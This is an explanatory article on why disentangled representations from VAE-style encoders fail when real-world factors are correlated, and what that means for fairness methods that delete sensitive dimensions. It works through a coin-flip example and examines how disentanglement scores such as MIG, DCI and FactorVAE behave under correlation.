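# Why disentanglement does not hold on real-world data, and what that means for fairness methods

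## What disentanglement means and why fairness methods use it

A disentangled representation is a numerical description of data in which separate parts stand for separate properties of what the data depict. Machine-learning researchers have worked on such representations since at least the early 1990s, mostly for images, hoping they would be easier to interpret and reuse than the features a neural network normally produces. By the late 2010s, some also saw a use for them in fair decision-making. If a person's gender is encoded in one known part of the description, a developer can remove that part and predict from the rest.

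An encoder, usually a neural network, turns the pixels of a photograph of a person into a short list of numbers, perhaps ten. The list is called the code, or representation, and each number in it is a dimension. The factors of variation are the properties that differ between photographs and help determine the pixels, such as head direction, lighting, hair length, smile, age and gender. In a disentangled code, one dimension changes when the smile changes and barely moves otherwise. In an entangled code, one dimension responds to several factors, so the same number might change with a broader smile or a few more years of age.

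### The variational autoencoder and its variants

Most methods for learning disentangled codes extend the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A VAE trains the encoder together with a second network, the decoder. For the photograph of the smiling woman, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each dimension, which describe a range of plausible values rather than a single one. The training procedure draws one value from each range, and the decoder turns these values back into an image.

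Two terms then determine how training adjusts the networks. The reconstruction term is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the original pixels. The penalty term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's ranges and a fixed distribution, the prior. It is zero when the two match and grows as they differ. For the prior, Kingma and Welling used a standard bell curve in every dimension, with the dimensions independent of each other. Training needs no labels, so nothing in it ties a dimension to a property that a person would name.

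Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, changed one number in this recipe. They multiplied the penalty by a weight β larger than 1, so that training maximises

reconstruction − β × KL(code distribution for the image ‖ prior),

and β = 1 gives back the ordinary VAE. Why a heavier penalty should separate the factors is not obvious. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, offered an intuition: each dimension works like a noisy channel, and the penalty caps how much information all the channels together can carry. Under a tight cap, the best use of the channels is to transmit whatever improves the reconstruction most. When they raised the cap gradually on images of simple moving shapes, the code first carried position, then scale, then shape and rotation. Factors that matter by different amounts call for different precision, and the encoder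 sets its precision dimension by dimension, which favours giving each factor a dimension of its own. On images of a single blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position, an ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four dimensions, while a β-VAE used two.

Results on photographs of faces were more mixed. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Higgins and colleagues found that an ordinary VAE entangled head direction with emotion, glasses and gender. Their β-VAE separated head direction, emotion and hair style. But another of its dimensions ran from an elderly man to a younger woman, so it encoded both age and gender. Deleting that dimension to remove gender would also have removed information about age.

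A large β also blurs the reconstructions. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, traced the blur to the make-up of the penalty. Averaged over a dataset, it splits exactly into two quantities: the mutual information between image and code, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and the distance between the prior and the overall distribution of codes. Raising β pushes down both, although only the overall distribution bears on independence between dimensions. Their method, FactorVAE, therefore leaves the ordinary penalty alone and subtracts a further term, γ times the total correlation:

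KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × q(z₂) × … × q(z_d) ).

Here q(z) is the distribution of whole codes across the dataset, and the product is what that distribution would be if its d dimensions were independent. Total correlation is zero exactly when the dimensions are independent. Kim and Mnih could not compute it directly, so they shuffled each dimension separately across a batch of images, which breaks any link between dimensions, and trained a second network to distinguish shuffled codes from real ones. The better this network can distinguish them, the higher the estimated total correlation. They warned that a low value is "necessary but not sufficient" for disentangling, since an encoder that ignores the image and emits random noise also has a total correlation of zero.

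### Two senses of the word

The word "disentangled" covers two different properties, factor alignment and code independence. Factor alignment means that each part of the code responds to only one factor. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) describes the most common understanding of disentanglement as a one-to-one correspondence between factors and dimensions. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) states factor alignment as a condition on the derivatives of each dimension with respect to each factor. In the matrix of these derivatives, after some reordering, only the diagonal may differ from zero. Code independence means that the parts of the code are statistically independent across the dataset, which total correlation measures. The more recent *Disentanglement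 as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) defines disentanglement through independence, with each independent component tied to its own dimension.

A code that is perfectly aligned and loses no information has independent dimensions if and only if the factors are independent. In such a code, dimension 1 is a reversible function of factor 1, and dimension 2 is a reversible function of factor 2. Reversible functions leave mutual information unchanged, so the two dimensions share exactly as much information as the two factors do. Independent dimensions don't guarantee alignment, though, even when the factors are independent. If two independent factors follow bell curves of equal width, their sum and difference are also independent, yet each mixes both factors. Higgins and colleagues made the same point about principal component analysis, a standard technique whose dimensions are uncorrelated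 but generally match no factor.

When the underlying factors are correlated, a code cannot both record each factor separately and have independent dimensions. Träuble and colleagues use the example of foot length and body height. It is easy to imagine either changing alone, but tall people tend to have long feet. An aligned code records the two lengths separately, so its dimensions are correlated. A code with independent dimensions has to record something else, such as overall size in one dimension and departure from the usual proportions in another. VAE-based methods assume independence because their prior has independent dimensions, and Roth and colleagues say these methods "conflate" the two goals. Kim and Mnih conceded that their own definition suits synthetic data better than most realistic datasets.

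Later theory has mostly kept alignment and dropped independence. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, point out that in pictures of fruit, a dimension that records only shape will still reveal colour when the shape is a banana's, however good the encoder. They therefore require only that a part of the code carry no information about other factors once its own factor is known. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, define factors by how they act on the observed data, so the definition does not change when the factors become correlated. These are better definitions of what an encoder should do, but they have a drawback for fairness, because they accommodate correlation by allowing information that a fair code is supposed to lack.

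### The gaps that fairness methods try to close

A fairness method starts with a target, the label that a classifier should predict, and a sensitive attribute, on which the prediction should not depend. For the photograph, let the target be whether the person smiles and the sensitive attribute be gender. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions:

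| P(predict smile, given a woman) − P(predict smile, given a man) |.

The equal opportunity gap is the same comparison restricted to people whose true label is positive, here those who really are smiling. Both measures are still used, for instance in *FairNVT* (2026) on face photographs.

The measures can give very different results for the same classifier. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity partly because of two problems with demographic parity. If loan repayment rates differ between groups, a classifier that predicts every repayment correctly has a parity gap, and closing the gap means introducing errors. Parity also permits a lender to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. A perfect classifier always has an equal opportunity gap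 of zero, but this is an advantage only where the labels are reliable, since the measure treats them as correct.

Demographic parity nevertheless suits methods that edit a representation, because its definition does not involve the target. These methods can therefore try to guarantee it before anyone has decided what to predict.

### Find, delete, train

These methods find the part of the code that holds the sensitive attribute, delete it or overwrite it with noise, and train any classifier on the rest. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) explains the reasoning. If the rest of the code is independent of gender, so is every prediction computed from it, for any target and any classifier. The parity gap is then zero, even if the classifier is trained without a fairness constraint. Users can also delete several attributes at once,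 so one user can remove gender and another can remove both gender and age with the same trained encoder. The paper's method needs the sensitive attributes during training, to steer each into its own dimension, but not afterwards, which is useful where law or practice makes such data hard to collect.

Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, considered a more ambitious case in which nobody records the sensitive attribute. If an aligned code keeps the target and the sensitive attribute in separate parts, and the two attributes are independent in the data, the sensitive part does not help predict the target, so the best classifier can ignore it without being forced to. They assumed this independence throughout and left dependent factors out of scope.

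Later work applies the general idea without a VAE. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer et al., 2026) divides the internal features of an ordinary classifier into a "Fair Space", which is used for the prediction, and a "Sensitive Space", which the classifier never receives.

The plan relies on both senses of disentanglement. Finding the sensitive part requires alignment, because otherwise there is no single part to find. Deleting that part works only if the remainder is independent of it. When the sensitive attribute is correlated with other factors in the data, a code cannot be both aligned and independent. Those other factors can then act as proxies, which are features that differ from the sensitive attribute but help to predict it, as hair length does for gender. Because of proxies, which Hardt and colleagues call redundant encodings, a classifier that never receives the sensitive attribute can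 still discriminate by it. Deleting the gender dimension of an aligned code leaves the hair-length dimension, which still helps to predict gender.

Researchers measure leakage, the information about the sensitive attribute that remains in the code, with a probe, which is a classifier trained on the frozen code to predict that attribute. A high score shows that the information is there, but a low score doesn't prove it is absent, since a stronger probe might recover it. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) makes the general point that probe performance depends on the probe as well as the code. Leakage also doesn't establish that a given prediction is unfair. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a network may carry information that its later computations never use. Leakage still matters in fairness work because the promise covers any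 classifier that someone might later train on the code.

### Two coin flips

A small example shows the conflict. Suppose the target is whether a person is smiling, and the sensitive attribute is whether the person is a woman or a man. Half the people are women, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men are smiling, so half of all the people are smiling. A perfect encoder writes the target in one part of the code and the sensitive attribute in the other, with no mixing or noise. A developer then deletes the sensitive part.

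What remains is an exact copy of the target. A probe that guesses "woman" for every smile and "man" otherwise is right 80% of the time, where blind guessing would manage 50%. In bits, gender starts with an uncertainty of 1. Given the target part, the uncertainty falls to that of an 80/20 coin, which is 0.722, so the target part carries

1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.278 bits

about the attribute that the developer removed. A classifier that reads off the target perfectly predicts a smile for 80% of women and 20% of men, a demographic parity gap of 0.6. Its equal opportunity gap is zero. By the standard of Almudévar and Ortega the encoder is beyond reproach: once the target is known, the target part reveals nothing further about gender.

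A classifier that uses only the target part can reduce the parity gap only by becoming less accurate. For any such classifier that performs at least as well as chance, the gap equals 0.6 × (2 × accuracy − 1), so it reaches zero only when accuracy falls to 50%. A classifier that also receives the person's gender can reach a gap of zero at 70% accuracy, by changing three-eighths of its "smile" predictions for women to "no smile" and three-eighths of its "no smile" predictions for men to "smile". Deleting the sensitive part therefore means that parity requires a greater loss of accuracy, because it removes the information this correction uses.

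Requiring the parts of a code to be independent does not fix the method either. Suppose gender and target behave like two independent fair coin flips. A code could record gender in its first part and whether gender and target agree in its second. These parts are independent, and together they determine the target. Removing the first part leaves a code that is independent of gender, as the method requires. But the remaining code is also independent of the target, because knowing that two coins agree does not reveal how either one landed. A classifier using it would have a parity gap of zero but could only guess the target.

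### A gap in the encoder and a gap in the data

Real encoders also mix factors. To model this, suppose the target part copies the target for a random 80% of photographs and copies gender for the other 20%. The table compares this mixing encoder with the perfect one, on independent coins and on coins that agree 80% of the time. In every row, the developer has deleted the sensitive part, and the classifier predicts whatever value the target part holds.

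| Data | Encoder | Accuracy on target | Probe accuracy on gender | Leakage in bits | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Aligned | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Mixing | 90% | 60% | 0.029 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 80% agreement | Aligned | 100% | 80% | 0.278 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 80% agreement | Mixing | 96% | 84% | 0.366 | 0.68 | 0.2 |

The encoder gap arises because the code mixes factors, and a better encoder would close it. The data gap arises because the target and sensitive attribute are correlated in the world or in the sample, and a better encoder would not close it as long as the target part still records the target faithfully. A probe score of 84% alone doesn't show how much each gap contributes. Someone who expected 50% from a well-disentangled code would attribute all 34 extra points to the encoder, when 4 come from the encoder and 30 from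 the data.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, drew much the same distinction on real photographs. They trained one classifier to guess a person's gender from the correct labels of the objects in a picture, and another to guess it from the outputs of a model that recognises those objects. Both were tested on equal numbers of men and women, so chance was 50%. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the first classifier was right 67.7% of the time and the second 70.5%. But the model makes mistakes, which should make gender harder to guess from its outputs. When the correct labels were given enough random errors to match the model's accuracy, gender could be guessed from them only 60.5% of the time. That is about 10 points lower than from the model's outputs, a gap that the labels do not explain.

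They then discarded pictures until each object appeared about equally often with men and with women. Leakage from the labels dropped to 53.2%, while leakage from the model's outputs stayed at 63.2%. On imSitu, a set of pictures of human activities, the figures after balancing were 54.0% for the labels and 74.8% for the outputs. Part of the gap may come from the format, since the classifier given the model's outputs received graded scores, while the one given the labels received only yes-or-no values.

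Wang and colleagues' suggested explanation also complicates the division in the coin example. Children may appear more often in pictures of cooking, and more often alongside women, without anyone having labelled the children. A model that treats a child as evidence of cooking then leaks gender, even though the cooking label is balanced across genders. Judged against the labels, this leakage is the model's fault, but the correlation it uses was already in the photographs.

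## How disentanglement is scored, and what the scores say when factors are correlated

To separate an encoder gap from a data gap, researchers need to measure alignment as well as leakage. They have proposed about a dozen scores since 2017, and nearly all compare a code with labels for the factors behind each image. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) sorts the scores by how they work. Some hold one factor fixed and check which dimension stays constant, some compute the mutual information between factors and dimensions, and some train a model to predict the factors from the code.

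Some scores measure whether each dimension responds to only one factor, while others measure whether each factor is encoded in only one dimension. A developer who wants to delete gender from a code needs both properties, because the deleted dimension must encode only gender and no other dimension can encode it.

### Holding one factor fixed

Higgins and colleagues introduced the BetaVAE score with their β-VAE. To compute it, a researcher picks a factor, such as object size, and draws pairs of images that share the same size but vary freely in everything else. The researcher encodes both images in each pair and records how far their codes differ in each dimension. A dimension that encodes only size will differ by close to zero. These differences, averaged over many pairs, form one training example. The researcher then trains a linear classifier on many such examples to predict which factor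 was held fixed, and the classifier's accuracy is the score.

Kim and Mnih showed that an encoder can get a perfect score while ignoring a factor. Their β-VAE encoded the horizontal position, vertical position and size of simple shapes in three dimensions, but did not encode rotation. The classifier still reached 100%, because whenever none of the three dimensions stayed constant, the fixed factor had to be rotation. Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, rescales each dimension by its overall spread and finds the one that varies least while a factor is fixed. A majority vote then assigns each dimension to a factor. The code has no dimension for rotation that would vary least when rotation is fixed, so the score falls.

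Neither score strictly penalises codes that mix factors. Carbonneau and colleagues advise great caution with this whole group of scores. They built codes in which every dimension was a weighted average of two factors. The BetaVAE score stayed perfect even when the two weights were equal, because each factor still left a recognisable pair of dimensions with the smallest differences.

Both scores also need images in which one factor is fixed and the rest vary freely. Rendering software can produce them, but in a photo collection where most women smile and most men don't, fixing gender also makes smiling vary less.

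### Comparing factors and dimensions by mutual information

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the Mutual Information Gap (MIG). For each factor v, it compares the two dimensions that share the most information with that factor:

MIG = average over factors of [ I(v; z₍₁₎) − I(v; z₍₂₎) ] / H(v).

Here I is mutual information, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the most and second most informative dimensions. The entropy H(v) is the uncertainty about the factor before anyone looks at the code. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) describes the calculation as filling in a matrix with one entry for each pair of dimension and factor, then subtracting the second-largest entry in each factor's column from the largest.

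Chen and colleagues considered using the largest entry alone. They added the subtraction because codes that spread two factors over the same two dimensions, or that store one factor twice, would otherwise score too well.

However, as Carbonneau and colleagues point out, MIG does not test whether a dimension encodes only one factor. Suppose a code has two dimensions. The first takes four values, one for each combination of gender and smile, and the second is constant. The first dimension determines both factors and the second contains no information about either, so MIG is 1. Yet deleting the dimension that encodes gender would also delete smile.

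The Modularity score, from Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, covers that case by comparing factors within a dimension. With M factors, the score of a dimension z is

1 − Σ I(v; z)² / [ (M − 1) × I(v*; z)² ],

where v* is the factor that shares the most information with z, and the sum runs over all the others. The four-valued dimension scores 0 if gender and smile are independent. Ridgeway and Mozer chose not to require that a factor occupy only one dimension. An angle, for example, is often better stored as a sine and a cosine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree get similar codes. Their formula has a weakness of its own. Because it divides by the largest value, a dimension that encodes almost nothing can still score well by chance.

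### Predicting the factors from the code

Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) trains a small predictor of each factor from each dimension. For each factor, it then subtracts the second-best dimension's performance from the best dimension's, much as MIG does.

DCI, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It trains one predictor per factor and gives it the whole code. The researcher then works out how important each dimension was to each prediction. In a linear model, the importance is the size of the dimension's weight. In a random forest, which combines many decision trees, it is how much the splits on that dimension improved the predictions. Dividing the importances of dimension j by their sum gives shares pᵢⱼ, one for each factor i, and

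disentanglement of dimension j = 1 + Σᵢ pᵢⱼ log_M pᵢⱼ.

With two factors, the logarithm has base 2. A dimension with 90% of its importance for gender and 10% for smile gets

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53,

and a dimension with equal shares gets 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The overall score is an average in which dimensions with more total importance count for more. If the 0.53 dimension had three times the total importance of the other, the code would score 0.40.

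Completeness uses the same formula with factors and dimensions swapped, so it is high when each factor depends on few dimensions. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. Locatello and colleagues compared DCI disentanglement, among other scores, with unfairness across 12,600 models.

Carbonneau and colleagues judged DCI with a random forest to be the best all-round choice, though it was the slowest score they tested and needs careful tuning. When they stored every factor in two identical dimensions, the random forest version gave a completeness of 0.7. The version with lasso, a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero, gave a perfect 1.0 because it gave weight to only one copy. A developer who relied on the lasso version could delete one gender dimension without noticing the second.

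### Scoring the coin flips

The earlier example, in which smile and gender are two coins, shows how correlation affects these scores. As before, the mixing encoder's smile dimension copies gender for 20% of photographs. Both encoders also have a second dimension that copies gender exactly. The DCI column uses ordinary linear regression as the predictor.

| Data | Encoder | FactorVAE score | MIG | Modularity | SAP | DCI disentanglement |
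|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Aligned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Independent | Mixing | 1 | 0.75 | above 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 80% agreement | Aligned | 1 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 80% agreement | Mixing | 1 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

On correlated coins, the perfectly aligned code has a MIG of 0.722. Its smile dimension carries the full 1 bit about the smile, but its gender dimension also carries 0.278 bits about the smile, because women in this population smile more often. The score is the gap between these two amounts, and the calculation for gender is the same. The mixing encoder gets 0.75 on independent coins, so someone comparing MIG across the two datasets would prefer the worse encoder. Modularity and SAP also rank the mixing encoder higher in this comparison.

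One remedy is to calculate how high an aligned code could score on the same data. *SimVAE* (2019) reports MIG next to a "ground truth" value, calculated by treating the factors themselves as the code. For the correlated coins, that value is 0.72. Dividing each encoder's MIG by 0.72 gives 1 for the aligned encoder and 0.77 for the mixing encoder, which is close to the 0.75 that the mixing encoder gets on independent coins.

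DCI disentanglement stays at 1 for the aligned encoder because its predictor receives both dimensions at once, so the score measures what each dimension adds to the other. The smile dimension already determines the smile, so the gender dimension adds nothing and gets zero weight. SAP also trains predictors, but each receives a single dimension, and gender alone predicts the smile 80% of the time, so the correlation affects the SAP score.

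This protection depends on the predictor. A random forest usually chooses each split from a random subset of the dimensions. When the subset leaves out the smile dimension, the tree splits on gender instead, and gender gains importance for predicting smiles.

DCI can also give a low score to the wrong dimension. The mixing encoder's smile dimension contains some gender, so the regression predicts the smile best by subtracting a little of the gender dimension. This makes the gender dimension important for both factors. It scores 0.41 on independent coins, although it is an exact copy of gender, while the smile dimension, which contains both factors, scores 1.

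Some researchers avoid the problem by training on correlated data and scoring on data in which the factors are independent. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) does this. In its tests, methods that simply forced the parts of the code to be independent lost information about the factors, while methods without that constraint kept it but left more overlap between the parts. An uncorrelated test set isolates the encoder gap, but researchers can build one only if they can recombine factors freely. It also doesn't show how much a code leaks in the correlated population where people will use it.

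*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trained and evaluated its models on correlated images of simple 3D scenes. With zero to three correlated pairs of factors, the FactorVAE score stayed between 0.93 and 1.00 and the DCI score between 0.80 and 0.84. The paper takes this as evidence that its method is robust to correlation. The coin-flip example is a reason for more caution, because its FactorVAE score is 1 in all four rows and the mixing encoder's DCI score rises as the coins become correlated.

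### Minimality and sufficiency

Almudévar and Ortega designed two scores for factors that depend on each other. They based the scores on four conditional independence properties, each of which requires some mutual information to be zero given another variable. Let z be the dimension meant for the factor y, and x the image.

| Property | Condition | What it means for a smile dimension |
|---|---|---|
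| Factors-invariance | I(z; other factors, given y) = 0 | Among people with the same smile label, z reveals nothing about gender |
| Nuisances-invariance | I(z; nuisances, given y) = 0 | Among people with the same smile label, z reveals nothing about irrelevant details such as shadows |
| Representations-invariance | I(y; other dimensions, given z) = 0 | The other dimensions add nothing about the smile to what z reveals |
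| Explicitness | I(y; x, given the whole code) = 0 | The code keeps everything the image reveals about the smile |

They prove that two conditions are enough to guarantee all four. A dimension is minimal if I(z; x, given y) = 0, meaning that everything it records about the image concerns its own factor. Minimality implies factors-invariance and nuisances-invariance. A dimension is sufficient if I(y; x, given z) = 0, meaning that it records everything the image reveals about its factor. Sufficiency is equivalent to representations-invariance and explicitness together. Real dimensions only approximate these conditions, so the scores are fractions:

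minimality = I(z; y) / I(z; x),  sufficiency = I(z; y) / I(y; x).

To estimate them, Almudévar and Ortega sort the values of each dimension into bins, 20 in their main experiments, and do the same for any factor that is not already categorical. They obtain I(z; y) by counting how often each bin occurs with each factor value. Because the encoder always gives the same code for the same image, I(z; x) is the entropy of the binned dimension. They also assume that the image determines the factor, so I(y; x) is the entropy of the factor. For the overall scores, they take the best-matching factor for each dimension, or the best-matching dimension for each factor, and average.

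In the coin-flip example, the aligned encoder scores 1 on both measures whether or not the flips are correlated. When they are correlated, its smile dimension still leaks 0.278 bits about gender, so a perfect score rules out an encoder gap but not a data gap.

With this estimate, sufficiency is MIG without the subtraction, which Chen and colleagues decided against. Dropping the subtraction removes the sensitivity to correlation, but it also brings back one of the problems they wanted to avoid. A code with two identical gender dimensions has perfect minimality and sufficiency, even though deleting one of them leaves gender fully readable from the other.

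Almudévar and Ortega first tested the scores on codes they constructed. They drew 5,000 samples of four factors with five values each, and varied how strongly the factors depended on each other and how much each dimension of the code mixed them. They wanted a score that equals 1 for every aligned code and rises with dependence when a code mixes factors. Only minimality and sufficiency met both criteria. With maximal dependence, the FactorVAE score, MIG, SAP and Modularity never reached their maximum. DCI disentanglement and completeness hardly changed with dependence, but they fell short of 1 even for aligned codes with independent factors. When irrelevant noise was added to each dimension in a separate test, only minimality fell.

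When dependence is maximal, though, their formula makes all four factors identical, so there is nothing left to disentangle, and no score could show which one a researcher had held fixed.

The two scores were also more stable on trained networks. Almudévar and Ortega trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets, then introduced correlations between one, two or three pairs of factors, or between one factor and all the others. As dependence grew, the sufficiency ranking of encoders still matched how well a classifier trained on 1,000 examples could predict a factor from one dimension, while the other scores matched this much less well. This agreement partly follows from the definition of sufficiency, which measures how much the best single dimension reveals about a factor. The result for minimality is more informative because minimality tracked an independent measure, the Interventional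 Robustness Score, which tests whether a dimension stays the same when other factors change. Most other scores were weakly or negatively related to that measure.

Both scores have limits on face data. If a dimension records how broad a smile is, and its values fall evenly into 20 bins, it holds log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. A yes-or-no smile label can account for at most 1 of those bits, so the dimension's minimality cannot exceed 0.23, however well it separates smiling from gender. If a concept needs several dimensions, the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the estimate soon becomes impractical.

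### Testing the scores on encoders with known flaws

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested disentanglement scores without training an encoder. They usually drew 1,000 samples of five factors and computed each code from them with a formula, so they knew exactly how good the code was. The factors were independent, correlated, or tied together by an exact rule, such as one being the cube of another. The codes included clean copies of each factor, linear mixtures, codes with missing factors, codes with more dimensions than factors, and pure noise.

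In a survey of 62 papers on recovering hidden factors, the most common score was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), used in 25 of them. MCC pairs each factor with one dimension and averages the strength of their correlations. A dimension can therefore score high because it predicts its factor well, even if it also mixes in other factors. Suppose a dimension equals one factor plus half of another, with both factors on the same scale. Its correlation with the first factor is 0.89 if the factors are independent and 0.99 if they have a correlation of 0.9. The dimension is equally mixed in both cases, but when the factors are correlated, the second helps to predict the first. Joshi and colleagues proved that, for mixtures of this kind, MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1.

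MIG is wrong in the opposite direction, scoring clean codes too low. For clean codes with at least five factors, it fell from about 0.8 with independent factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99. Even 0.8 is too low, since a clean code with independent factors should score 1.

DCI disentanglement dropped for a clean code when one factor was an exact function of another, because a flexible predictor can recover either factor from either dimension. More data did not remove the drop, but a linear predictor can avoid it, since each factor is still a simple multiple of its own dimension. For codes that mixed factors even moderately, the score fell to near zero, which makes it hard to compare imperfect encoders. But the score for mixed codes rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of dimensions grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. Scoring a large network's features against a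 few labelled attributes also involves many more dimensions than factors, so a high score there is little evidence of disentanglement.

For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend R², the share of each factor's variation that a predictor can explain from the whole code. R² is steady under correlation, but it does not test alignment because, as they note, it can't distinguish a code with one dimension per factor from a linear mixture. Gender can therefore have a high R² even if the code has no separate gender dimension that a developer could delete.

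Joshi and colleagues also disagree with Almudévar and Ortega about what a good score should do. Joshi and colleagues require a score to depend only on the encoder, so they count a rise caused by correlation as an error. Almudévar and Ortega want a mixing encoder to score higher when the factors are more correlated, because most of what it records then concerns the right factor. In the coin example, correlating the coins raises the mixing encoder's minimality and sufficiency both from 0.77 to 0.88, but it also raises leakage from 0.029 to 0.366 bits. The scores improve while the problem they might help diagnose gets worse, so the stricter requirement of Joshi and colleagues seems more useful for fairness work.

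The scores need different amounts of data. MCC settled by about 100 samples in most settings, but chance easily inflates it. On pure noise with half as many dimensions as samples, MCC was 0.83. Joshi and colleagues consider it unreliable with fewer than ten samples per dimension, so by their standard a 4,096-dimensional code needs about 41,000 labelled examples. DCI, R² and MIG needed around 500 samples, and MIG produced no value with 50. Carbonneau and colleagues likewise found most scores close to their final value by 1,000 samples. Joshi and colleagues advise computing every score on a random code of the same size as a baseline.

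Their experiments exclude discrete factors, such as gender labels, and encoders with random outputs, such as those in VAEs, so the exact figures may not carry over to fairness methods. MIG's failure does carry over, as the coin flips show.

### When only a few attributes have labels

All of these scores need labels for the factors, and most need labels for every factor that might be mixed in. Rendering software supplies these labels for synthetic images, and some machines record them too. *GDLAM* (2026) computes Modularity, MIG and DCI on real robot recordings, using seven logged quantities that describe the motion of the robot's arm and gripper. A face photograph has no such record of lighting, head angle or hair length. Kim and Mnih wrote in 2018 that without labels the only option was to vary one dimension at a time and look at the decoded images, which they considered slow and subjective.

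Carbonneau and colleagues tested the effect of partial labels by scoring a perfect code for eight independent factors against fewer and fewer of those factors. MIG, SAP, DCI and the FactorVAE score stayed at their maximum, but Modularity fell because it treats dimensions that encode unlabelled factors as faulty.

A score computed only from labelled factors also can't show whether a dimension mixes in unlabelled ones. If gender and smile are labelled but age is not, the β-VAE dimension that mixed age and gender could score on DCI and Modularity as if it encoded only gender.

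If gender is the only label, DCI disentanglement and Modularity are undefined, because their formulas would use a logarithm with base 1 or divide by zero. A researcher can still compute gender's own term in MIG, its completeness and its sufficiency, which show whether one dimension holds the attribute and whether others share it. Minimality can also be computed. It would be low for the age-and-gender dimension because its denominator includes everything the dimension records, but it would not show whether the excess was age, lighting or noise.

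Software can now supply some of the missing labels. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to label videos of people talking. On 100 samples, the model's labels matched those of human annotators 100% of the time for sex, 84% for hair colour, 72% for lighting and 63% for shirt colour. On two synthetic datasets, scoring disentanglement methods with the model's labels gave almost the same ranking as scoring them with the true labels.

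Errors of that size can still distort a score. If a balanced yes-or-no label is wrong at random 16% of the time, it shares only 0.37 bits of information with the true value, so a dimension that captured the factor perfectly would have a sufficiency of only 0.37. Random errors affect all groups alike, but if the model mislabels hair or lighting more often for women than for men, its errors add a correlation with gender that is not in the photographs.

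A probe for gender needs only gender labels, and it can find information that scores for single dimensions miss. Suppose one dimension is a fair coin flip, and a second records whether that flip matches the person's gender. Neither dimension alone contains any information about gender, so gender's sufficiency is zero. A probe that receives both can recover gender every time.

If the target is labelled too, a probe can also help separate the encoder gap from the data gap. In the correlated coin example, 80% of smiling people are women, so a probe tested only on smiling people is right 80% of the time if it always guesses "woman". The aligned encoder's smile dimension cannot improve on that, because it has the same value for everyone in the group. The mixing encoder's smile dimension raises accuracy to 84%, because its value is "no smile" for a smiling person only when it has copied gender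 instead of smiling and the person is a man. On real photographs, a similar gain could also come from an unlabelled proxy such as hair length, and telling the two causes apart would require labelling hair length too.

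## A test of 12,600 models on synthetic images with independent factors

Software that renders images can vary each factor independently of the others, which removes the data gap. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues used such images for the largest early test of whether disentangled codes lead to fairer predictions. All 12,600 models they tested came from an earlier study, in which an overlapping team had asked whether disentanglement works without labels.

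### Many codes fit the same images

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee an aligned code from images alone unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

The proof constructs a mixed code that fits the images exactly as well as the aligned one. Suppose an object's brightness and size are independent, and an aligned code records each as a percentile. Each percentile can be converted to a position on a standard bell curve, so that the 50th percentile becomes 0 and the 84th becomes 1. Plotted against each other, the two positions form a round cloud of points, which keeps its shape when rotated or reflected. We can therefore replace the two positions with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, without changing the cloud's shape. When converted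 back to percentiles, the new numbers are still independent and have exactly the same distribution as the old ones.

But each new number depends on both factors. An object at the 84th percentile for both brightness and size gets the new values 92 and 50. If its size alone drops to the 50th percentile, both values change to 76.

A decoder can undo this mixing before it generates the image, so both codes produce the same images with the same probabilities. A method that receives only images therefore can't tell which code is aligned. Penalizing total correlation doesn't help, because total correlation is zero for both codes. Almost every angle of rotation gives such a mixture, so there are infinitely many, and the same construction works whenever there are two or more independent, continuous factors.

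The theorem does not rule out success on data with a helpful structure. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proved that images alone can determine the factors, even correlated ones, under two main conditions and some technical ones. Each factor must change the image in a direction at right angles to the effect of every other factor, and every combination of factor values must be possible. Face photographs may fail both conditions, because smiling and ageing both deepen the lines around the mouth, and hardly any young children have beards.

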